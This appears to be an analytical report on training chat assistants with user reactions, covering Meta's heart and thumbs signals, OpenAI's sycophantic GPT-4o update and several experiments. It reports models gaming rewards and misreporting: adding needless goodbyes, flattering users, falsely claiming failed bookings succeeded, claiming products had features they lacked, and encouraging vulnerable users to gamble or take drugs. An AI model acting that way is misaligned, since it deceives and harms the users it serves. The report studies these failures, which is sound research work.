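|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the smaller increase runs from about 1 to 19 per cent, which is probably too narrow because Han and colleagues treated every message as independent. They assigned users, not individual messages, to versions, and one enthusiastic user can give many hearts.

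They report that helpfulness fell by 4 per cent for the moderate version and 16 per cent for the aggressive one. Those percentages mean little, because the helpfulness score comes from a Bradley–Terry model and has no natural zero. The gaps are more informative when converted into choices between replies. If each gap were the same on every prompt, the helpfulness model would predict that people prefer the baseline's reply to the moderate version's 52 per cent of the time, and to the aggressive version's 56 per cent.

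Farewells can explain only a small part of the extra hearts. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely to get a heart as an average message. If that ratio stayed the same, raising the share of such messages from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent would increase hearts by about 2 per cent, not 28. Counting "bye" misses other goodbyes, such as "Have a wonderful day!", but farewells of all kinds would have had to appear in about another quarter of all replies to explain the whole increase. Most of the increase probably came from the more cheerful tone, which Han and colleagues noticed when they read the replies and confirmed with a sentiment classifier. Length wasn't a factor, since it changed by only 1 or 2 per cent.

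The farewells still made the assistant's replies worse. When a user who had already been chatting greeted the assistant again, the baseline model asked how it could help, while a model trained on hearts said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, because the moderate version didn't repeat itself, although its use of "bye" nearly tripled.

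Meta's assistant learned to add goodbyes to ordinary replies, making them sound like the last reply in a conversation. The peak–end rule might instead lead one to expect an assistant that saves its best work for the last reply. But the training method scores one reply at a time, which encourages goodbyes in any reply and gives the assistant no reward for building a conversation towards a good finish.

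Han and colleagues don't report whether users of the three versions came back at different rates. This is an unfortunate gap, because they chose hearts partly for their link to retention. That link is only a correlation, so an assistant that gets more hearts by being bubbly wouldn't necessarily keep more users.

A smaller experiment in the same work tested whether a reward model trained on ratings of unrelated replies can rank replies to the same message. Han and colleagues took a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators had compared pairs of replies, kept one reply at random from each pair, and labelled it good or bad according to whether the annotators had preferred it. A reward model trained on these single labels was only about 3 per cent less accurate than one trained on the pairs. This is encouraging for the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but annotators had judged every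 pair in the dataset, so the experiment did not address the main problem with user ratings, which is that users choose when to give them.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's chat characters

Nie and colleagues built 15 versions of Meta's chat characters between January 2024 and April 2025, starting from Meta's Llama 3.1 model, and released the last eight after the public launch in July 2024. They typically tested each of those eight for a week, giving the new version to a random 10 per cent of traffic and comparing the results with those from another 10 per cent that had the current version.

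They measured success in two ways. *Engagement breadth* is their name for the weekly activity measure described earlier. *Engagement depth* is the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among people who used the characters at all:

depth = Σ Sᵢ / (number of users with Sᵢ > 0),

where Sᵢ is user i's total for the week. Depth can mislead on its own, because people who stop using the product drop out of the average. If 90 users send 20 messages a week and 10 send 2, depth is 18.2. If the 10 light users leave, depth rises to 20, although nobody is using the product more. Breadth would fall in that case, so it is useful to have both.

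The table also shows *win rates*, the percentage of prompts for which a reward model scores the new version's reply above the previous version's. Nie and colleagues calculated them separately for prompts from users and prompts from internal testers.

| Version | Win rate, users' prompts | Win rate, internal prompts | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
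| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both measures. By their own figures, six did, because breadth fell slightly with version 8, although that fall could easily be chance. The overall trend is still clearly positive, but it reflects everything the team changed, not just the rewards. For example, version 9 let users ask for images, and the team attributes a 1.7 per cent gain in breadth to that change, which is as large as the version's entire gain.

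Version 12 was the failure, because the people who used it became less engaged. Yet the reward model scored its replies to users' prompts higher than version 11's 70.7 per cent of the time, the highest win rate of any version. On internal prompts its win rate was only 43.7 per cent. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model overrated. They also blame an excess of emojis, but this explanation is doubtful because their results table shows emojis in 16.7 per cent of version 12's replies, compared with 20.2 per cent of version 10's.

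Nie and colleagues responded by limiting the win rates of new versions, but they give two different limits. When discussing version 12, they say win rates should stay below 65 per cent and ideally near 60. When discussing user signals, they say their method keeps win rates below 70 per cent. The lower limit fits the results badly, because versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it and were among the most successful. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within it, but version 14 reached 68.1 per cent. A limit of 70 per cent would have excluded only version 12, but it rests on that single failure. The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign, because it was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for every other version.

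Version 12 is weaker evidence about users' reactions than it might seem, because the reward model behind the 70.7 per cent learned from paid annotators' comparisons. Nie and colleagues cite version 12 as one reason for not optimising user signals directly, but they don't say how much those signals contributed to it. The failure shows that a model can exploit a learned reward even when the labels come from trained annotators who had to judge each reply. However, the user signal models don't seem to have predicted the problem. In a small study, their predictions of a thumbs-up and of the user continuing trended upward from version 7 to version 12, so they were still rising when engagement fell.

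### Four faults in the thumbs

Nie and colleagues describe four biases that make user signal models easy to exploit.

One arises because users usually leave clarifying questions unrated. A model that predicts thumbs-ups therefore scores long answers above clarifying questions, even when the assistant needs to ask one.

They call the next fault *ending bias*. Users typically give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so the reward model learns to score those phrases highly.

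The share of reactions that are positive also varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can predict reactions well from the type of conversation alone, regardless of the quality of the reply. Suppose half of all ratings come from role-play, where 90 per cent are positive, and half from image requests, where 60 per cent are. A reward model that used only the type of conversation would still rank a random positive example above a random negative one 70 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. P[Love] scored 85 per cent on this measure, known as AUROC, but the score doesn't show how much of that depended on the replies.

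The reward models gave too much weight to the mood of earlier turns. If a user has already written "you're amazing", almost any next reply has a good chance of getting a thumbs-up.

Errors from earlier turns or the type of conversation do less harm, because they affect all candidate replies to a message about equally. The biases against clarifying questions and towards farewells do more harm, because one candidate can ask a question or say good night while another doesn't.

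Nie and colleagues publish no figures for any of the four faults. They don't report what share of thumbs-ups falls on the last turn, how much a farewell adds to the predicted score, or whether farewells became more common in any version of the characters. Han and colleagues' counts of "bye" support the claim, but they come from a different product and from hearts, which users may find a more natural way to say goodbye than a thumbs-up. All the evidence for ending bias in deployed systems therefore comes from one company, which measured it for hearts but described it without figures for thumbs.

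Meta also has signals that favor keeping the conversation going. A reply that ends the conversation lowers the chance that the user continues within ten minutes, and probably the number of messages sent. Nie and colleagues rank candidate replies by the predicted chances of a thumbs-up and of the user continuing, so a farewell might raise the first and lower the second. The combined score still doesn't measure quality, since a user who has what they came for should be free to leave, and a reply can keep people talking without helping them.

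Correcting the reward model may not be enough to remove a habit either. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from replies before scoring them, so using emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They attribute the rise to the assistant imitating the style of earlier turns in its prompts. The same could happen with farewells if developers train on conversations in which the assistant has already said goodbye.

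### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Nie and colleagues write that ending bias reproduces the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT, but OpenAI explains that sycophancy differently. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had by default. Users quickly complained of flattery. When one user asked, as a joke, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

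OpenAI published two accounts of its GPT‑4o update within a week. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to revise how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In the second, more technical account, from 2 May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

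That explanation is plausible, since any new reward reduces the relative weight of the old ones. But OpenAI doesn't say what the primary reward was or how much weight the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had, and it calls its account an early assessment. It also says each change had looked beneficial on its own.

Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

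*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI had tested several candidates for the update. Users preferred the replies of one, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it the next day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH flattered users and was too eager to keep the conversation going. After the release, other teams looked for the cause and concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

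OpenAI was unlikely to catch the problem with its A/B tests, because it judged them by thumbs, choices between two replies and patterns of use, and it had trained the model on some of the same reactions. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well both in training and in such a test. Han and colleagues' test has the same weakness, because they trained the model to earn hearts and then judged it by how many it received. Meta noticed the failure of version 12 of its characters because it measured how much people used them, which was separate from the reward.

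### Were endings to blame at OpenAI?

Meta made the connection to the ends of conversations, which OpenAI doesn't mention in either account. The behaviour reported for ChatGPT doesn't look much like ending bias. Meta AI learned to close conversations and ask fewer questions, whereas employees complained that HH kept trying to prolong conversations. It is still possible that many of ChatGPT's thumbs-ups came at the end, after polite thanks, and that training on them made the model gushing throughout.

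A simpler explanation is that users like agreement at any point in a conversation. The newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply. Someone who has just described a business plan has a personal stake in hearing that it is brilliant, unlike a paid annotator reading the same exchange. This stake would bias ratings of the second turn as much as ratings of the last.

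The way OpenAI collected feedback also makes conversation endings a less likely explanation for the flattery. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that GPT-4o owed much of its appeal to training on users' choices between two replies, which ChatGPT asked for millions of times a day. In a passage that the blogger ziyunli quotes in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, people involved in the training say the company called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Both replies come at the same point in the conversation, so any effect of their position cancels out. Training on these choices could still produce flattery if users tend to pick the more flattering reply.

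The newspaper's account and OpenAI's may both be right, because a model can learn from both comparisons and thumbs. But the thumbs reward that OpenAI added in April is unlikely to explain all of the sycophancy. When OpenAI withdrew HH, it restored GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them.

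### What OpenAI has done with user feedback since

In August 2025, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving how it measures usefulness over the long term, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It said it cares more about whether users leave having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. OpenAI didn't explain how it had changed the training or how it finds out whether users got what they came for. The one concrete measure in the post is whether people return daily, weekly or monthly.

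That measure might not have stopped the April update, since users came back to HH more often. In a Wall Street Journal excerpt reprinted by Mint, a person who worked on the model says relying on user feedback produced a "'wow' bump" in daily active users. According to the passage ziyunli quotes, early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on user signals did not improve much on its internal tests of science and reasoning. People were returning to a model that was more pleasant but not noticeably more capable. A longer test might have shown users tiring of the flattery, as the most vocal ones did within days, but others did not tire of it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, some of whom had used it for many hours a day.

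OpenAI has continued to rely on users' reactions. In October 2025, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told employees that the newer and safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo he linked to set a goal of raising daily active users 5 per cent by the end of the year. Altman then asked employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to the Wall Street Journal article, which Low (2025) reposted. According to Mint's excerpt, Altman thought by then that the company had dealt with the worst effects of the approach.

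Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, it took account of feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth, and that it lets users choose a style such as "friendly". Letting users choose avoids some of the problems with pooled ratings, because people who want warmth can get it even if most raters don't want it, but users can still choose a style that flatters them.

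OpenAI says that GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with GPT-4o, as Digital Trends reports in *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the research group Transluce found that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was less likely to reinforce possible delusions. These results suggest that a company can reduce flattery while still using feedback from users, but they don't show which change was responsible, because OpenAI also added new evaluations and consulted mental-health professionals.

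OpenAI was still paying people to rate ChatGPT's replies in 2026, according to documents that the news site 404 Media obtained and the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai describes in *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT*. Some commentators, including Futurism in *Sweating AI Bullets*, had taken Altman's memo to mean that users would replace professional raters. OpenAI's raters work out what a user wanted, score ChatGPT's replies from 1 to 7 and explain their scores. Their guidelines require them to watch for excessive flattery, unsuitable emojis and replies in which ChatGPT claims to have human feelings. One rater said that the guidelines change often and are sometimes hard to reconcile. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human ratings to improve Claude, drawing on conversations from users who have allowed this.

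## What does a model learn when users rate at the end?

If users judged a conversation by the mean quality of its turns, training on their ratings would reward the same improvement equally in any turn. Some improvements would not raise the rating if users instead averaged the conversation's peak and its end. The table applies both rules to the earlier conversations A (6, 6, 6, 6, 6) and B (3, 3, 9, 3, 8), counting the best turn as the peak.

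| Change | Effect on the mean | Effect on the peak–end average |
|---|---|---|
| B's second turn improves from 3 to 4 | +0.2 | 0 |
| B's last turn improves from 8 to 9 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| A gains a closing turn worth 8 | +0.33 | +2 |
| B stops after its third turn | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| A's three middle turns fall from 6 to 0 | −3.6 | 0 |

The closing turn raises A's peak–end score from 6 to 8 because it is both the best turn and the last, while the mean rises only to 6.33. Ending B after its best reply also raises B's score, even if the user still had questions.

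Real users probably fall between the two rules. If the mean made up half of a rating, and the peak and the end a quarter each, improving B's second turn by one point would raise its rating by 0.1, and improving its last turn by one point would raise it by 0.35.

### Would the middle get worse?

The last row of the table shows that terrible middle turns wouldn't lower a peak–end rating, but training doesn't particularly encourage them. Answering badly saves the model no effort, and the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model discourages changes that earn no reward. If the second reply affects neither the rating nor later turns, the best policy under that penalty is to write it as the reference model would, so the middle turns would stop improving. They might even get better, because the model uses the same parameters for every turn, and learning to give good final answers probably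 helps with earlier ones. Sharing parameters can also spread bad habits, such as the goodbyes that Meta's assistant added in the middle of conversations.

The model also can't predict which turn will be the last. Suppose the user is equally likely to leave after any turn of a five-turn conversation. Improving any turn by one point then has a 0.2 probability of gaining 0.5 through its effect on the ending, which averages 0.1. The incentive is the same for every turn, but it becomes uneven if the model can detect an ending, for example because the user writes "one last question", or can cause one by saying goodbye.

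The peak–end rule could also encourage a model to take risks or to avoid them, depending on whether users find the best or the worst moments of a conversation more intense. Suppose one assistant's replies are always worth 6, while another's are worth 3, 6 or 9 with equal probability. Both have a mean of 6. Over five turns, the erratic assistant's best reply is worth 8.6 on average, so if users remember the best reply, its expected peak–end score is 7.3, compared with 6 for the steady assistant. If they remember the worst reply instead, the erratic assistant's expected score is 4.7.

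### Simulated users whose final mood is the reward

Some researchers have trained models with rewards that depend on the end of a conversation, although with simulated users. *RLVER* (2025) describes training a model to comfort a simulated user whose mood is a score from 0 to 100. The score changes after every reply, and the final reward is

final reward = mood after the last reply / 100.

A user whose mood goes 50, 20, 60, 90 produces the same final reward as one whose mood goes 50, 65, 80, 90, although the average moods are 55 and 71. But the final reward still depends on replies in the middle of the conversation, because a hurtful second reply lowers the mood that later replies start from. The method also uses the current mood as a reward at intermediate steps, so it isn't a clean test of rewarding only the end.

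*EmoLLM* (2026) combines scores for each turn with an emotional reward calculated after the conversation finishes. It treats phrases such as "thank you", "bye" and "I understand now" in the user's message as signs that the conversation is over. In principle, a model could learn to prompt a "thank you" while the user's mood is high, so that the emotional reward is calculated at that point.

*EIBench* (2026) rewards the model for the final outcome and also for each turn that makes the simulated user less upset or more willing to engage.

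Experiments with simulated users can't show how real users' memories would affect a model, because a simulated user's mood follows whatever rule the researchers or the simulating model apply. Other developers avoid this problem by not training on whole conversations. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes cutting each open-ended training conversation down to the first user message and having an AI judge compare the model's reply with a fixed alternative. This method can't favour endings, but it also can't directly teach a model to recover from a mistake it made earlier in a conversation.

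### A model that learned to please its raters

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model would do to get good ratings. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations about personal problems, travel and event bookings, risky decisions, and politics. Other language models played the users and rated every reply from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged these ratings over each conversation (though one appendix says they added them up). They treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on them with KTO, and repeated the process with the new model.

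The reward therefore came from ratings of single replies, and each conversation contained only one or two of the model's turns. This makes a peak–end effect very unlikely, so the experiment is about what users reward, not how the timing of a rating affects it.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged simulated users to gamble, steal or take drugs if they wanted encouragement. In the booking conversations, the tool always failed, but users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

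In the conversations about personal problems, the model also learned to treat users differently. When only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, it identified them from background notes that described them as gullible, and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. In another run, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned the harmful behaviour even faster. When the opening messages were identical and the model could tell users apart only by their responses, it behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of those with others.

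The conversations about risky decisions provide some evidence about timing. Simulated users who took the risk had a good experience and then rated later replies more highly. The model learned to raise those later ratings by leaving the dangers out of its earlier advice, which made users more likely to take the risk.

Doing the same over a long conversation is harder. In exploratory runs with up to ten turns, training was unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with runs of one or two turns. Williams and colleagues attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. Methods for training on long conversations have improved since 2024, so these results are only weak reassurance.

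Adding safety data did little to prevent the harm, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that all the users were simulated and that some of the situations were unrealistic. They argue that these limitations matter less because a model can target a small minority of users, so only a few real users would need to give such ratings.

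### Rating before and after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used ratings from the end of a conversation and varied how much the rater knew. A simulated customer, who needed one particular feature and preferred a low price, asked a shop's chatbot about three products with features that only the chatbot could see. The customer then decided what to buy, if anything. Llama-3.1-70B compared two such conversations from the customer's point of view and chose the better service, either straight after the purchase decision or after also learning whether the product had the feature.

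The researchers separately calculated how much the customer had benefited. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying a product without the feature scores −1. Otherwise,

benefit = lowest price of a suitable product / price paid.

For example, if two televisions have the required resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one scores 0.77. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B.

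| Training method | When the rater judged | Satisfaction, from −1 to 1 | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | before learning the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | after learning the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | before learning the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | after learning the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average benefit of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of customers bought something without the feature they needed. Customers still gave nearly perfect ratings. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training on early ratings also reduced customers' benefit in simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice.

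Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 real people, who went through similar purchases using replies prepared in advance. Right after deciding, they rated the version trained on early ratings 3.74 out of 5 and the version trained on later ratings 3.69, so ratings given at the end of the conversation didn't show which version had served them better. After they learned whether their product met the requirement, they rated the versions 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64 per cent for the first version and 23 per cent for the second.

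The training used simulated raters. To check them, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people to judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the language model on all ten. That is encouraging, but ten matches out of ten would still happen about one time in nine if the true rate of agreement were 80 per cent.

They also worked out how long a rater needs to wait. Suppose the benefit at each later step varies within a range of width w and counts for less by a factor of γ per step. If the rater sees N steps of consequences, the error in comparing two conversations is at most

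γ^(N+1) · w / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and w = 1, this limit is 9 if the rater sees no consequences, 1.1 if they wait 20 steps before rating, and 0.05 if they wait 50. The calculation assumes that the rater adds up the consequences correctly, but someone who knew exactly how things had turned out could still give the last turn too much weight.

Late ratings didn't remove every incentive to mislead, because customers learned only about the product they had bought. One chatbot recommended a $950 dishwasher with adjustable racks without mentioning a $770 model that also had them, and the customer bought the $950 one.

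The shopping experiment is about what raters know when they judge, not extra weight on the last turns, because a false claim about a television is just as harmful in the first turn as in the last.

What users know also seems to affect their ratings of Claude. In the data Sharma and colleagues analysed, the share of thumbs-up was below average when there were signs that the assistant had distorted users' value judgements or actions, but above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs. People who believe something false don't know they have a reason to complain. But the signs of distorted judgements and actions often included expressions of regret, so the low ratings partly result from how the researchers identified those conversations.

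### A taste for agreement

People also like replies that take their side, regardless of when those replies come. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read one reply that either supported them or agreed with Reddit. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds and evaluated it afterwards. The table shows how much higher the supportive version scored on scales from 1 to 7.

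| What participants saw | Participants | Quality of the response | Intention to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply, in a warm or neutral style | 804 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| One reply, supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| An eight-round chat | 800 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

The first two experiments used single replies, which have no middle or ending, so the peak–end rule can't explain their results. The eight-round chat also can't show which rounds mattered, because the model was either supportive or critical throughout.

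Agreement also affected what people wanted to do about the conflict. After the live chat, participants who had talked to the supportive model rated themselves about one point out of seven more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received support.

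The experiments had no neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so some of the difference may come from people disliking criticism rather than liking praise. A warm style alone did not significantly change the quality ratings, but hearts in Meta AI seem to have risen largely because of a more cheerful tone. This may be because hearts and quality ratings measure different things.

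Agreement and timing would reward different behaviour. Suppose flattery makes any reply in conversation A feel like a 7 instead of a 6.

| Where the assistant flatters the user | Mean | Peak–end average |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 6 | 6 |
| Second turn only | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| Last turn only | 6.2 | 7 |
| Every turn | 7 | 7 |

Flattery in any turn raises the rating if users judge a conversation by the average of its turns. If they judge by the peak and the end, flattery in the last turn is enough, and adding it earlier doesn't raise the rating further. Where a trained model flatters users is therefore a clue to which kind of rating it learned from, but not proof, because a habit learned from last turns could spread to earlier ones.

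### The missing experiment

A short search found no experiment that trained a language model on real people's ratings of whole conversations and then separately measured the peak, end and mean quality of its new conversations.

Two papers come close to addressing how these ratings affect training. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024) divides a score that a person gives after a conversation among its turns, using the sum-of-rewards assumption, which would pass on any bias towards peaks or endings. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) uses a language model to divide the score instead, based on the transcript and, in one version, descriptions of people's tone of voice, gaze and facial expressions. It reports notable improvements in people's judgements of conversation quality. But people who give endings extra weight would also prefer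 a model that had only improved its endings, so an overall judgement can't reveal the bias.

For a direct test, researchers could train two copies of the same model. The first would learn from a single rating that users gave at the end of each conversation, and the second from the average of the ratings that another group gave after every turn. A third group would then rate each turn of new conversations with both copies. If end-of-conversation ratings favour endings, the first copy should get higher ratings than the second in the last turns but not in the middle.

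The comparison at the end would need fairly few conversations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of δ between two averages, researchers need about 16 · v / δ² ratings for each model, where v is the variance of the ratings. If replies are equally likely to be worth 3, 6 or 9, the variance is 6, and detecting a difference of 0.3 points takes about 1,070 middle turns per model. That is about 360 five-turn conversations with three middle turns each, or more if turns within a conversation tend to be similar. Training would probably need far more conversations, because a single rating of a whole conversation gives little information about any one turn.

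## Which changes bring the signal closer to average quality?

Users who judged conversation B (3, 3, 9, 3, 8) by its peak and end would give it 8.5, but the mean of its turns is 5.2. Developers can try to close that gap by asking for ratings differently, changing how much each reaction counts, or building a reward model that accounts for how people judge. Dividing a rating more finely among turns, or using scores only to rank candidate replies, doesn't correct a rating that was already skewed. A short search found no test of the remedies below on a language model, so the evidence comes from psychology, simple games and robots.

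### Asking about random turns

An assistant could ask users to rate the reply they have just read, at turns it picks at random, instead of waiting for them to react. If everyone answered, ratings of B's turns would average 5.2 over many conversations, regardless of how users remembered the whole conversation. A single answer is a poor estimate of that average because ratings of B's turns have a standard deviation of 2.7. With 1,000 answers, the standard error of the average falls to 0.09, so each user needs to answer only rarely.

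A conversation's length isn't known in advance, so the simplest rule is to ask for a rating after each reply with a fixed probability, such as 1 in 200. Long conversations then get more rating requests than short ones. Suppose one conversation has five replies worth 8 each and another has fifty worth 4 each. The mean over turns is 4.4, while the mean over conversations is 6. Developers who want the mean over conversations can divide the weight of each rating by the number of turns in its conversation.

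Asking users for ratings at random misses those who leave before answering. A user who closes the window as soon as a spreadsheet formula works never rates the reply that fixed it. This method may therefore undercount good last replies, whereas ordinary thumbs ratings overcount last replies. Other users will dismiss the question because they are busy or annoyed. But the developer knows whom the assistant asked and can compare response rates between turns.

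The questions also interrupt people, and an answer about the fourth reply may still reflect the user's delight at the third.

### Showing the record

People might rely less on memory if they could see the whole episode while rating it. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) discusses this for people who compare two attempts by a simulated robot. A line plot shows an entire attempt at once, whereas viewers have to remember a video and may give extra weight to its later and more intense parts. A static display should therefore bring judgements closer to the equal weighting that reward models usually assume.

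Bewley and Lecue's own method depended on equal weighting, because it credited each time step with an equal share of an attempt's estimated quality. They still used videos, but played the two attempts side by side in an endless loop with no time limit. They hoped this would "partially mitigate the peak-end effect" but didn't test whether it did. They also admit that equal weighting is popular because it is mathematically convenient, and that the psychological evidence for it is weak.

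The format in which people see ratings may matter, since they neglected duration when they read the ratings as numbers but not when Liersch and McKenzie showed them a graph. This is only indirect evidence about how much weight people give to peaks and endings.

A one-line summary of each turn, shown next to the rating buttons, might help more than the scrollable transcript that chat apps already provide. The transcript alone is probably not enough, since few people reread fifty messages before rating a conversation. The summary would have to be accurate, and one written by a language model could change the emphasis. Paid annotators can read the whole transcript, but this takes them more time.

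### Teaching raters a rule

Developers can also ask people to judge in the way the reward model assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested this with a delivery game in which a van earns and loses money. Participants compared pairs of routes, and the researchers tried to get them to judge by either each route's total reward or its regret, meaning how far the driving fell short of the best possible.

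One group saw the relevant number beside each route. Another learned to calculate it and practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on the last 12. A third group received only a differently worded question. The table shows the percentage of choices that followed the intended rule.

| Intervention | Intended rule | Control group | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number on display | sum | 48.6 | 75.3 |
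| Number on display | regret | 55.9 | 75.8 |
| Training | sum | 53.7 | 75.5 |
| Training | regret | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| Training, then a different game | sum | 60.0 | 86.3 |
| Training, then a different game | regret | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| New question only | sum | 54.8 | 65.2 |
| New question only | regret | 69.9 | 68.7 |

Displaying the number works well but requires the developer to know the true rewards, which would make the ratings unnecessary. Training people is more realistic, but the group trained on sums also answered a different question, "which path has the highest score so far?", while the control group said which path they preferred. Part of the effect may therefore come from asking people to compare totals.

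Changing only the question is easy, but the effects vary. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" raised agreement with the sum by about 10 percentage points, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no clear effect on agreement with regret. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the van to a random place, the researchers asked which path people would prefer to start with, hoping they would consider the van's prospects at the end of the route. The choices instead moved significantly closer to regret, which measures the quality of the decisions themselves.

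The groups in the training and question experiments had only nine or ten people each, and the statistical tests treated every choice as a separate observation. A few unusual participants could therefore have influenced the results more than the reported significance suggests.

Training also tired some people. Participants who learned about regret and then switched to a different game rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 1.2 for those who learned about sums. Their training did not affect their choices in the new game.

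When the researchers asked participants who had learned to use sums how often they agreed that the path with the higher total was better, they averaged 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for the regret rule. Training people to use a rule can thus make them report judgements they don't fully share. It can also fail to improve the final system. Drivers trained on the sum group's choices did worse than drivers trained on the control group's choices, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of working out individual rewards from totals.

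For chat, the same approach would mean teaching annotators to score each reply and then average the scores. Companies can't train millions of users, but they could ask them "How good were the replies on average?" instead of "How was this conversation?" Nobody in the delivery game learned to average, so it doesn't directly support either change. People also don't always follow the wording of a question, as the colonoscopy patients' ratings of their total discomfort showed.

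### Weighting reactions by position

If users choose when to react, developers can give more weight to reactions from turns where people rarely react. The usual weight is 1 divided by the estimated chance of a reaction. *USM* describes a recommendation system that weights survey answers from different people this way, and the same calculation applies to turns in a conversation.

Suppose there are 1,000 conversations of five turns each. Users react to 1 per cent of the replies in the first four turns and 5 per cent of the final replies. Half of the earlier replies and 80 per cent of the final ones are satisfactory, and users are equally likely to react whether or not they are satisfied.

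| | First four turns | Last turn |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 4,000 | 1,000 |
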